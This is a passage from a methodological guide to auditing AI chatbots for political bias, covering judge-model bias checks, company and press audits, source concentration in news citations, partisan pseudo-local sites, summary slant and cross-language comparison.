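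Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), claims more than this evidence supports. A model that wrote neutral text on every issue would score 0 throughout, which would put it 1 point from a party that mildly agreed or disagreed with every statement and 2 points from one that strongly agreed or disagreed. The method would therefore place the model closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances from the parties may largely reflect how firmly each party answered. Auditors can check for this by adding two imaginary models to the comparison, one that is always neutral and one that always agrees.

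Auditors can also compare models with voters. Röttger and colleagues compared eight models from 2024 with Democratic and Republican volunteers on a voting website, using 20 of the IssueBench topics. The models were closer to the Democrats on all but three topics. On ten topics, they were more extreme than either party's voters. For instance, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, but the models scored about −0.5, the score they would get if about three-quarters of their answers opposed it and the rest supported it.

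Despite this apparent amplification, the models may be more consistent than the voters without being more extreme, because the two scales measure different things. A score of +1 means that all the voters support a policy or, for a model, that all its answers do. A model that gives the same mildly favourable answer every time therefore scores as high as one that is strongly in favour.

### Scoring with human raters

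People can judge whole answers without a party questionnaire. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. On 18 of the questions, Americans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the study gathered 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, who compared anonymous answers head to head. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

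Both Democrats and Republicans said that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, so the result doesn't just reflect conservative suspicion. The study averages 250 judgements for each combination of model and topic, enough to measure quite precisely how people saw those answers. But it covers only 30 topics, and adding more raters wouldn't show whether the result holds for others.

### Using a judge model and checking it for bias

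Judge models are cheap enough to run on every answer in a large audit. For IssueBench, two people labelled 500 answers and disagreed on only 14. The researchers then tried 13 models with eight sets of instructions and chose Llama 3.1 70B, which best matched the human labels. It sometimes confused answers that argued only in favour with those that argued mostly in favour, but it almost never mistook support for opposition.

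High overall agreement doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased. Forum AI tuned its judges until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. A judge could reach that figure and still lean left or right. Suppose, for example, that people would label 200 of 1,000 answers left-leaning, 200 right-leaning and 600 neutral.

| People's label | Judge: left | Judge: neutral | Judge: right |
|---|---|---|---|
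| 200 left | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| 600 neutral | 48 | 540 | 12 |
| 200 right | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 228 | 620 | 152 |

The judge's labels match people's labels on 180 + 540 + 140 = 860 answers, or 86%. But it labels 228 answers left-leaning and only 152 right-leaning, so 60% of the slanted answers seem to lean left. The chatbot in this example is perfectly balanced, so the judge's errors cause the entire apparent lean.

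Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Both errors would make a model rate a balanced set of answers as left-leaning.

To check whether the judge leans left or right, the auditor should have people from both political sides label a random sample of answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The auditor then compares the judge's errors across left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral answers, as in the table. The auditor can also write pairs of mirror-image texts, such as equally forceful attacks on a Democratic and a Republican tax plan, and check that the judge gives them equal and opposite scores.

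A second judge from a different company can reveal that the first favors its own company's models, although both judges can lean the same way. Bruinsma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge texts, including some written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They plan to have two people label 540 texts as a check, but their paper is a preliminary draft and the check isn't finished.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

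OpenAI wrote five questions from different political perspectives on each of its 100 topics. Some are deliberately provocative, such as one about why so many young women have been "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or mildly partisan questions and showed moderate bias mainly on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap seemed smaller than in earlier models.

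Anthropic tests whether a model gives equally good help to opposing sides, using the paired requests described earlier, and has published the method so that others can repeat it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its test placed two rivals slightly ahead of Claude.

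In Anthropic's test of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the chatbots' answers, including its own. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 as a second grader on 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders therefore differed partly on what counts as equal treatment, which the auditor has to define before grading starts.

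Both companies published these results in late 2025, for models they have since replaced. Developers can test a model before release, which outsiders usually can't. But a company that both designs the test and trains the model may, even without meaning to, train the model to do well on that test. Outside audits help show whether good scores carry over to other questions.

### Two outside audits from 2026

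In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The table combines the figures in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

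| Model | Only left | Both sides | Only right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, and all the percentages are consistent with 30 answers per model. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90% for GPT-5.5's left-only share and from about 27% to 61% for Claude's. The difference between these two models is probably real, but Claude and Grok differ by only one answer.

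The test also treats a two-sided answer as the balanced one on every question. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour. The other models therefore look more slanted on this question, though many people would prefer their answers. The Decoder makes a similar point about questions where a right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

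The Post is a news publisher, so it competes with chatbots for readers. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, also founded Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. Neither interest clearly favors a particular result, and the Post has published its code, so others can check the analysis.

Forum AI's audit, released in May 2026, is much larger, with 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts. Almost a quarter of the answers failed its neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed, since 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure give the same ratio as 1,600 and 100. ChatGPT had the most lopsided neutrality failures but by far the fewest factual errors, which appeared in about 9% of its answers.

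The audit's main result, that 90% of answers about elections were flawed, combines failures in accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources, so it isn't a measure of political bias. A combined failure rate can be much higher than the rate for each check. If half of all answers failed each of three independent checks, 87.5% would fail at least one.

Forum AI develops technology for evaluating chatbots, so it benefits if people think chatbots need outside evaluation. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, formerly ran news partnerships at Meta, which has its own AI models but was not among the companies tested. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and that Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

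### Why the audits disagree

The same company's models can look very different from one audit to the next:

| Audit | Task | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks in Swedish | Mostly neutral on 77 of 107 issues | More conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender |
| Washington Post | Political questions | 80% only left, 3% only right | 40% only left, 33% only right |
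| Forum AI | News questions | Failures lean left 16 to 1 | Failures lean right 4 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Paired requests from opposing sides | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |

The audits' results differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's test measures whether a model will help both sides when they ask, and the Post's measures which side the model presents when nobody specifies one. A model can help both sides on request and still favor one by default. In the Swedish study, models argued for a proposal in 83–93% of texts when asked to support it and against it in 97–99% when asked to oppose it, but some of them mostly wrote supportive texts under neutral framing.

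It is harder to explain why OpenAI's model was mostly neutral in Sweden but left-leaning in the Post's test. The two audits used different model versions, tasks and languages, and covered different countries' issues. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context plays a role, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States. But Denmark and Sweden have fairly similar politics, so a change of country can't explain why the Danish questionnaire placed models at or left of the centre while the Swedish writing tasks showed no clear party preference. The format of the test may matter more in that case.

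An auditor could test whether the task or the definition of slant is the cause by giving one model both sets of prompts and scoring all the answers by both methods. The task would be the cause if the result changed mainly with the prompts, and the definition would be the cause if it changed mainly with the scoring method.

The American audits agree more about the direction of the slant than about its size. Human raters, the Post and Forum AI all found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lean left when they lean at all. Human raters and the Post also found Google's models the most balanced. Grok's lean is less certain, because its slanted answers leaned right in Forum AI's audit but slightly more often left than right in the Post's.

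### Auditing for change over time

Companies update their chatbots often, so an audit can soon be out of date. The before-and-after test by Kröger and Barkett can detect such updates from the answers alone. The auditor asks the same questions several times on each of two dates. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are.

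To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the program pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them randomly into two groups and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real old and new answers, the auditor concludes that the chatbot has changed.

In one experiment, researchers instructed models to believe in a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, then asked them only general political questions. The test caught 185 of 186 such changes across three models. But if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor who ran it every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed. Lowering the risk per test to about 0.1% would keep the risk for the whole year near 5%.

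The auditor should also turn web search off, or save the pages that the chatbot retrieved, because new articles can change the answers even if the company has changed nothing. A genuine alarm shows only that the answers have changed, and a new writing style could trigger it as easily as a new political instruction. To find out whether the slant has changed, the auditor has to score the old and new answers together, using the same version of the judge model, because companies update judge models too.

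## Testing which news sources chatbots use

A chatbot's answer can be evenly worded and still rest on a few outlets, on foreign reporting about a local event, or on a website that a political group set up to look like a newspaper. To check for this, auditors put the same questions about recent events to chatbots and search engines, record the pages behind each result, classify the outlets and compare them. Kerche and colleagues did this for Latin America in a November 2026 study, and their procedure would work for other regions too.

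### Choosing events and writing questions

The events have to be more recent than the models' training data, or a chatbot may answer from that data and leave no sources to record. Kerche and colleagues took events from the month after 29 April 2025 from GDELT, a database that groups worldwide news coverage into events. For each of nine countries, they picked the 200 most-mentioned events and the 200 least-mentioned ones with at least five mentions. The least-mentioned events include minor local stories, for which a chatbot is most likely to lack local sources. After they removed events that GDELT had linked to the wrong country, 1,901 remained.

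GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question and translated it into the country's main language. One of the researchers checked 200 questions and found that 93% were clear without the headline. Some still didn't sound like questions a person would ask. For example, one asked whether the Associated Press was covering a court ruling on Venezuelans, which is close to asking for an Associated Press article.

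The researchers sent 49,207 requests in all to four models and three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo). They varied language and location separately, because people abroad often ask in a different language as well as from a different place. A "local" asks from the country in its own language, a "tourist" from the country in English, a "diaspora" user from the United States in the country's language, and a "foreigner" from the United States in English. Comparing locals with tourists shows the effect of language, and comparing locals with diaspora users shows the effect of location.

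### Why retrieved and cited pages must be kept apart

A chatbot's search step may retrieve twenty pages for the model, which then cites only three of them for the reader to check. Suppose that 45% of the outlets on a search engine's first page are domestic, compared with 40% of those the chatbot retrieves and 20% of those it cites. The search step then accounts for 5 points of the drop and the model's choice of citations for the other 20. An auditor who saw only the citations would find a 25-point drop and might wrongly attribute all of it to the search step. Neither the retrieved pages nor the citations show which pages shaped the text, since a model can use a page without citing it.

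Kerche and colleagues counted every retrieved page as a source, whether or not the chatbot cited it, but for GPT-4o mini they could get only the cited pages. If that model tends to cite the best-known outlets among those it retrieves, it will seem to rely on fewer outlets than the other models even if its searches were just as varied. Outside auditors can't correct for this without the full list of retrieved pages, which European rules may help researchers obtain.

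### Classifying the outlets

The next step is to decide which sites are news outlets and where they are based. GPT-4o mini sorted the sites by type, and its labels matched those of the internet company Cloudflare for 89% of 250 sites. About 215,000 of the study's 402,000 links led to news sites, and the results cover only those.

The researchers first identified an outlet's country by the ending of its web address, such as .br for Brazil. For endings such as .com, they used the country of registration or, failing that, the country where the most visitors came from. Registration can mislead, since a Peruvian newspaper could register its address through an American company. The researchers therefore classified by hand the 500 most frequent news sites, which accounted for 84% of the news results.

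"Domestic" describes only where an outlet is based. A domestic site may repeat government statements, and a foreign agency may have a reporter at the scene.

### Domestic news in Latin America

For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets in search results were domestic. The four models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, at roughly 30% to 38%. Most outlets in the search results were therefore already foreign, and the chatbots increased the foreign share further. Results for the other three kinds of user were mixed. The table shows how each model's share of domestic news differed from the average search engine's, in percentage points.

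| User | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | +1.5* | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | +5.9 | +1.0* | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | +3.4 | −0.4* | −2.3 | +1.8 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Grok returned less domestic news than search engines for locals, by 9.5 points, but slightly more for diaspora users, who asked in the same language from the United States. One possible reason is that search engines adjust more to the user's location than Grok does, which would raise the baseline for locals. Perplexity did not seem to adjust to location at all.

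The results also depend on which search engine the chatbots are compared with. Google returned the smallest share of domestic news of the three search engines. Against Google alone, GPT-4o mini's shortfall for locals was no longer statistically significant, but the other three models still fell short. In Peru, Google differed from the other search engines by more than 20 points, a larger gap than any in the table.

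### Measuring how concentrated the sources are

Counting the outlets in each answer would miss a chatbot that cites the same five every time. Kerche and colleagues therefore measure source concentration across answers. Pick two answers at random, then one outlet at random from each. The *effective number of outlets* is one divided by the chance that the two outlets are the same:

effective number = 1 ÷ average of (outlets in common ÷ (outlets in first answer × outlets in second answer))

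The average covers all pairs of answers. If each answer has one source, the effective number is one divided by the chance that two answers share an outlet. For example, six answers citing outlets A, A, A, B, B and C form 15 pairs. Three pairs match on A and one on B, so the chance is 4/15 and the effective number is 3.75. If the answers instead cite A, A, A, A, A and B, ten of the 15 pairs match and the effective number is 1.5.

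The estimate of 3.75 is higher than the three outlets that appear because the measure compares each answer only with other answers. It therefore estimates the size of the pool the answers are drawn from, which may include outlets that haven't appeared yet. Six answers allow only a very rough estimate, but the study had hundreds per country for most systems. The next table gives the study's results for questions about events in a single country.

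| System | Local user | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

For questions in English, every model drew on fewer outlets than every search engine. For local users, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity again drew on the fewest, but Claude and Grok drew on more than Google. Grok still drew on fewer than Bing. The gap is wide in English mostly because search engines offer many more outlets in English than they do to local users, while three of the four models change little. Small differences in the table mean little, because Claude was available in only five of the nine countries and Bing had no data for Brazil.

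With all nine countries pooled, GPT-4o mini's effective number for foreigners was 13.7, compared with 124 for Google. Perplexity's was 118.1, close to the search engines.

These results come from small or since-replaced models from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers queried through APIs rather than the apps. The study's search baseline also leaves out the AI summaries that now appear above many results. Repeating the study with current models would be inexpensive, but until someone does, the exact numbers are a poor guide to what a user in Lima sees today.

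### Comparing chatbots with Google News

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared the news outlets listed by three models with those in Google News. Every evening for a week in May 2025, the researchers asked each model for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and the Polish presidential election. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week. GPT-4o mini listed 11.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 15.2, though Gemini's lower figure could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test with 16 descriptions of the user, varying age, sex, wealth and politics, and found no significant change.

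They measured concentration with the *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality. The index is 0 if all outlets appear equally often and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all appearances. GPT-4o mini scored 0.78 and Google News 0.61, while Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from Google News.

The Gini index considers only the outlets that appear, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. If six answers all cite outlet A, the index is 0, which looks like perfect equality, even though the effective number of outlets is 1. A long list of rarely cited outlets also makes a varied system look unequal.

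A system that cites many outlets only once or twice can have a higher Gini index than another system even when its top outlets have a smaller share of citations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from a website where people put questions to two AI search models and choose the better answer. Perplexity's models had a higher Gini index than Google's (0.77 against 0.69), although their top 20 news outlets had a smaller share of their news citations (28.5% against 31.9%). Perplexity's models cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google's cited 881. An auditor should report the share of the top outlets or the effective number of outlets alongside the Gini index.

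OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations by either measure. Their Gini index was 0.83, and 20 outlets received 67.3% of their news citations. Reuters alone received 22.8%. Models from the same company cited very similar outlets, but the similarity was much lower between models from different companies. This suggests that the outlets cited depend more on the search system a company's models share than on the individual model.

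Only 9% of the citations in Yang's data were to news outlets. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the data are better evidence about everyday use than about political news.

### Whether the sources lean left or right

Yang rated each outlet by how often Democrats and Republicans shared its articles on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of Google's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 14.5% of OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any company's citations. Most of the remaining citations went to outlets near the centre.

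In an audit by Minici and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Claude listed outlets slightly further right than Google News did, and Gemini listed outlets slightly further left. All three differences were about 0.2 points or less on a scale from −3 to +3. The baseline was Google News rather than an even split between left and right, and earlier research that Yang reviews found that Google itself shows more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. A chatbot can therefore be to the right of Google News and still cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets.

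A preference for reliable sources could produce some of the lean. If raters judge right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than left-leaning ones, a chatbot that filters for reliability will cite fewer right-leaning outlets. Yang found that 90–96% of news citations with a quality rating went to high-quality outlets. But such ratings are uncertain too. In Minici and colleagues' audit, Claude's outlets were slightly less factual than Google News's according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, but more reliable according to a list kept by Wikipedia's editors.

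User preferences gave companies little reason to change which news sources their chatbots cite. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the answer people preferred and the political lean or quality of its sources.

### When the search engine leans more than the chatbot

An auditor can also count the parties and issues that the results mention. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, did this before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections. They sent neutral queries, such as "who should I vote for", from five European countries and 15 American counties. The study collected about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers.

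In Europe, the radical right's share of political mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than its poll share, but no more than the media did. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results matter more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, lowers that figure to 62%. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public.

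On these measures, ChatGPT's answers leaned less than Google's results. This is weak evidence about retrieval, however, because this version of ChatGPT had no web access and answered from its training. The researchers also counted mentions without measuring their tone, so a results page full of articles attacking a radical-right party would count as overrepresenting it.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

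NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots on American election questions and published the results in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified the site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

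The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. With 24 answers per chatbot, the 95% confidence intervals are about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok, so the order of the five chatbots in between is uncertain. The prompts concerned twelve partisan sites that NewsGuard had chosen in advance, so the 48.2% measures how often these sites appear in answers on the subjects they cover. The rate for election questions in general could be much lower.

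Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often in that period, so the chatbots may simply have found more of their articles. NewsGuard benefits if people worry about this problem, because its paid browser extension shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' election answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75% (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). Claude at first relied on established voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief as well in a second round of tests, so an audit of sources can evidently go out of date within one campaign.

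NPR examined sites of unknown origin that posed as local news and favoured Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used these sites while Google's products avoided them. In NewsGuard's test, however, Google's Gemini cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers. The tests used different questions and possibly different sites, so Google may have filtered out some networks and missed others.

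### How blocks and licences change the pool

Many publishers tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to collect their pages, and some sell access under licence. This limits which pages a chatbot can retrieve, so even a chatbot with no preference among sources will give skewed results. Suppose there are 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning articles on a subject, and 40% of the left-leaning articles but only 10% of the right-leaning ones are off limits. The chatbot can then retrieve 30 left-leaning and 45 right-leaning articles, so 60% of the available articles lean right. Sites that exist to influence readers have no reason to block crawlers, so they benefit from these restrictions, as state media do in training text.

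Yang's data fit the idea that licensing deals affect which outlets a chatbot cites. OpenAI's ten most-cited news outlets included the Financial Times, Axios, Time, El País, The Atlantic and Le Monde, whose publishers had all announced deals with OpenAI. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023, was Perplexity's fifth most-cited outlet but was not in OpenAI's top 20. However, a well-known newspaper would get many citations even without a deal. Nor does a deal guarantee citations. The Guardian announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, yet three months later Minici and colleagues found it less prominent in GPT-4o mini's lists than in Google News.

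A better test would follow the same outlets over time. If an outlet's share of citations rises from 2% to 5% after it signs a deal, while similar outlets without deals go from 2% to 3%, the deal probably added about 2 percentage points. Auditors should also record which crawlers each publisher blocks on the day of the test. Some companies use one crawler to collect training text and another for live search, and a publisher can block the first while allowing the second.

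### Swapping the outlet's name

If a chatbot cites Reuters often, the search engine may have ranked Reuters highly, Reuters may have had the best article, or the model may favour the name. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers give the model the articles directly, without a search engine, and change only the source label. If a model picks a text 65% of the time when it is labelled Reuters and 40% of the time when it is labelled as a small local paper, the difference of 25 percentage points is due to the name.

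Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, ran this kind of test on twelve mostly small models. They showed each model two equivalent versions of a news story, each attributed to a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards, controlling for order. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. The larger of these twelve models had stronger preferences, and those with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets similarly. If commercial chatbots share such a ranking, switching between them would do little to widen a reader's sources.

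A question about journalistic standards encourages a model to consider an outlet's reputation. When the two texts are equivalent, only the outlet distinguishes them, so even a faint preference could decide every choice. Khan and colleagues therefore also used real articles from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. The outlet still influenced the models' choices more than the content did, which helped explain why earlier research had found that models recommend left-leaning news. Telling the models to ignore the source had little effect.

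Favouring a reliable outlet is often sensible, since neither a chatbot nor a reader can check most facts. It becomes a weakness if the model relies on the outlet's name alone. Khan and colleagues found that models treat similar-looking names for an outlet alike and warn that impostors could exploit this. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A partisan site with a name like a respected local paper's might also benefit from this reliance on names.

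Other experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to news. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) swapped the displayed source of products, places to stay and academic papers, and all twelve models chose the same item more often when it was shown with a favoured source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting facts, and every model preferred information with a named source to information without one.

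### Whether summaries add slant

A chatbot can also change the slant of its source articles when it summarises them. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features of the Chrome, Edge and Perplexity Comet browsers. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and used a language model to rate the political lean of every article and summary.

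Summarizing removed slant far more often than it added slant. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles kept a neutral summary. Rating errors may account for some of the reduction. If the rater wrongly labels a neutral article left-leaning and then labels its summary correctly, this counts as slant removed. Rating the same articles twice would show how often that happens.

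Summaries neutralised 41.2% of the 835 articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of the 4,203 that were hostile to them. Leaving aside articles that gained a stance, about 491 favourable and 3,253 hostile articles would remain. The ratio of hostile to favourable articles would rise from 5.0 to 6.6, but the gap between them would shrink from 24% to 20% of all articles. An auditor who left out the neutral summaries would miss that the gap had shrunk.

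Edge was the most uneven, toning down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. After examining examples by hand, Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap between the parties may come from how the original articles express views. For example, open praise may be easier to leave out of a summary than criticism that is part of the reported events.

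*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found that summaries by nine models drifted towards the centre, and that Grok 4 was the most likely to express a political view. Whether this drift is an improvement depends on whether summaries are judged against neutrality or against their source. A neutral summary of a fierce editorial is less slanted than the original, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what the editorial argued.

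Summaries can also change an article's emphasis without changing its political lean. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries written by people and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis of any kind, especially on science and public health. This is compatible with the result from Xia and colleagues, who measured political lean and compared summaries with the original articles rather than with human summaries.

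Both studies tested summaries of single articles. When a chatbot answers a question from several pages, it can also introduce slant through how much space it gives each one. Lai and colleagues found little slant of this kind when they supplied a balanced set of articles, but a chatbot that does its own searching may retrieve a much more one-sided set.

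## Comparing answers across languages

Most of the audits described so far tested chatbots in a single language. But companies offer the same models worldwide, and someone who asks about an election in Hindi may get different facts, sources or emphasis from someone who asks in English. The difference is hard to measure because translation can change the question, the answer and the score.

### Three ways language changes an answer

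Training text has the most direct influence on how answers differ between languages. Models share much of what they learn between languages, but a question in Chinese tends to bring out what the model learned from Chinese text. In the training experiment by Waight and colleagues, extra articles scripted by the Chinese government changed the model's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. If newspapers in one language praise a policy that newspapers in another criticise, a chatbot's answers may well differ in the same way.

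Language also affects retrieval. A chatbot that searches in Spanish for the effects of tariffs may find articles about Mexican exporters. If it translates the question into English before searching, it may instead find articles about American shoppers and translate their contents into Spanish, so the user sees a Spanish answer either way.

The third influence is tuning, which developers do mostly in English. A chatbot might give a balanced answer about abortion in English but a one-sided answer in Swahili because no rater compared Swahili answers. But tuning can also make answers more alike across languages by carrying the preferences of English-speaking raters into all of them. In the experiment with five Western languages described earlier, tuning a model towards the left or right shifted its opinions in all five.

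### Writing equivalent questions

The question "How have the tariffs affected the country?" does not translate well. In Spanish, "the country" could mean Mexico, Spain or a dozen others. A careless translation might also use *tarifas* (usually prices or fares) instead of *aranceles* (customs duties). An auditor should name the country and the tariffs in every language, then ask native speakers who follow politics to check the wording. In their name-swapping audit, Elbouanani and colleagues had native speakers check machine translations into Russian and Chinese, and made sure that "Democrats" still meant the American party.

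Auditors comparing dozens of languages often rely on back-translation, in which they translate a question into another language and back to check whether the meaning has changed. Waight and colleagues did this with 108 questions per language and dropped the languages that GPT-4o handled poorly. Back-translation is inexpensive but misses some errors. For example, if "tariffs" is translated into Spanish as *tarifas*, which usually means "rates" or "fares", it could come back as "tariffs", and the auditor wouldn't see the mistake.

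The auditor also needs several wordings of each question in each language. If the answers to two English paraphrases differ as much as the answers to an English question and its French translation, the difference between the English and French answers may not be due to language.

### Separating language from location

Someone who asks in Hindi is usually in India, so the auditor should vary language and location separately, as Kerche and colleagues did. For instance, the auditor could ask in Hindi and English from both Delhi and Chicago. The auditor should send the questions at about the same time, since a news story can change within hours.

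### Testing the scorer in each language

A judge model may be stricter in one language than in another. To check, the auditor can have a professional translate 100 answers, then score both versions with the judge. Since the meaning is the same, any consistent difference comes from the judge or the translation. The auditor should also compare the judge's scores with those of native speakers in each language, because a judge that works well in English may miss sarcasm or a loaded political term in Turkish.

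Waight and colleagues reduced this problem by translating every English answer into Chinese and every Chinese answer into English. The judge then compared each pair twice, once with both texts in English and once with both in Chinese. This hid the original language of the question. It also helped cancel out any preference for text that reads naturally, because each answer appeared once in its original form and once in translation.

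### Why the raw gap misleads

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about Chinese politics in English and Chinese, and scores each answer from −1 (unfavourable to its subject) to +1 (favourable). The auditor also asks about neutral topics, such as museums, rivers and bicycles. The figures in this example are invented.

| Topic | English answers | Chinese answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
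| Neutral topics | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Politics minus neutral | | | 0.09 |

The Chinese answers about politics are 0.17 more favourable than the English ones, but the Chinese answers about museums and bicycles are also more favourable, by 0.08. The chatbot may write more politely in Chinese, or the judge may read Chinese as warmer. Subtracting that 0.08 leaves 0.09 to explain, so nearly half the raw gap is unrelated to politics.

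The subtraction assumes that the extra warmth is the same for all topics. If formal Chinese is especially polite about officials, some of the remaining 0.09 still comes from style. Questions about politics in countries that matter little to China, such as Uruguay, would be a better control than questions about bicycles.

The remaining gap is also less certain than the raw one, because it combines the errors of two measurements. With 200 questions of each kind, and gaps that vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error is about ±0.07 for the raw gap of 0.17 and ±0.10 for the remaining gap of 0.09. The auditor could be confident that the Chinese answers about politics are warmer, but not that the political subject matter contributes to the gap. Reducing the margin for the remaining gap to ±0.05 would take about 800 questions of each kind.

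Even a precisely measured gap of 0.09 doesn't show which language's answers are slanted. The Chinese answers might be too favorable to the government, or the English ones too critical. The auditor needs an outside baseline, such as expert evidence, to tell which. Repeating the test with web search turned off would show how much of the gap comes from retrieval.

### Asking about China in Chinese and English

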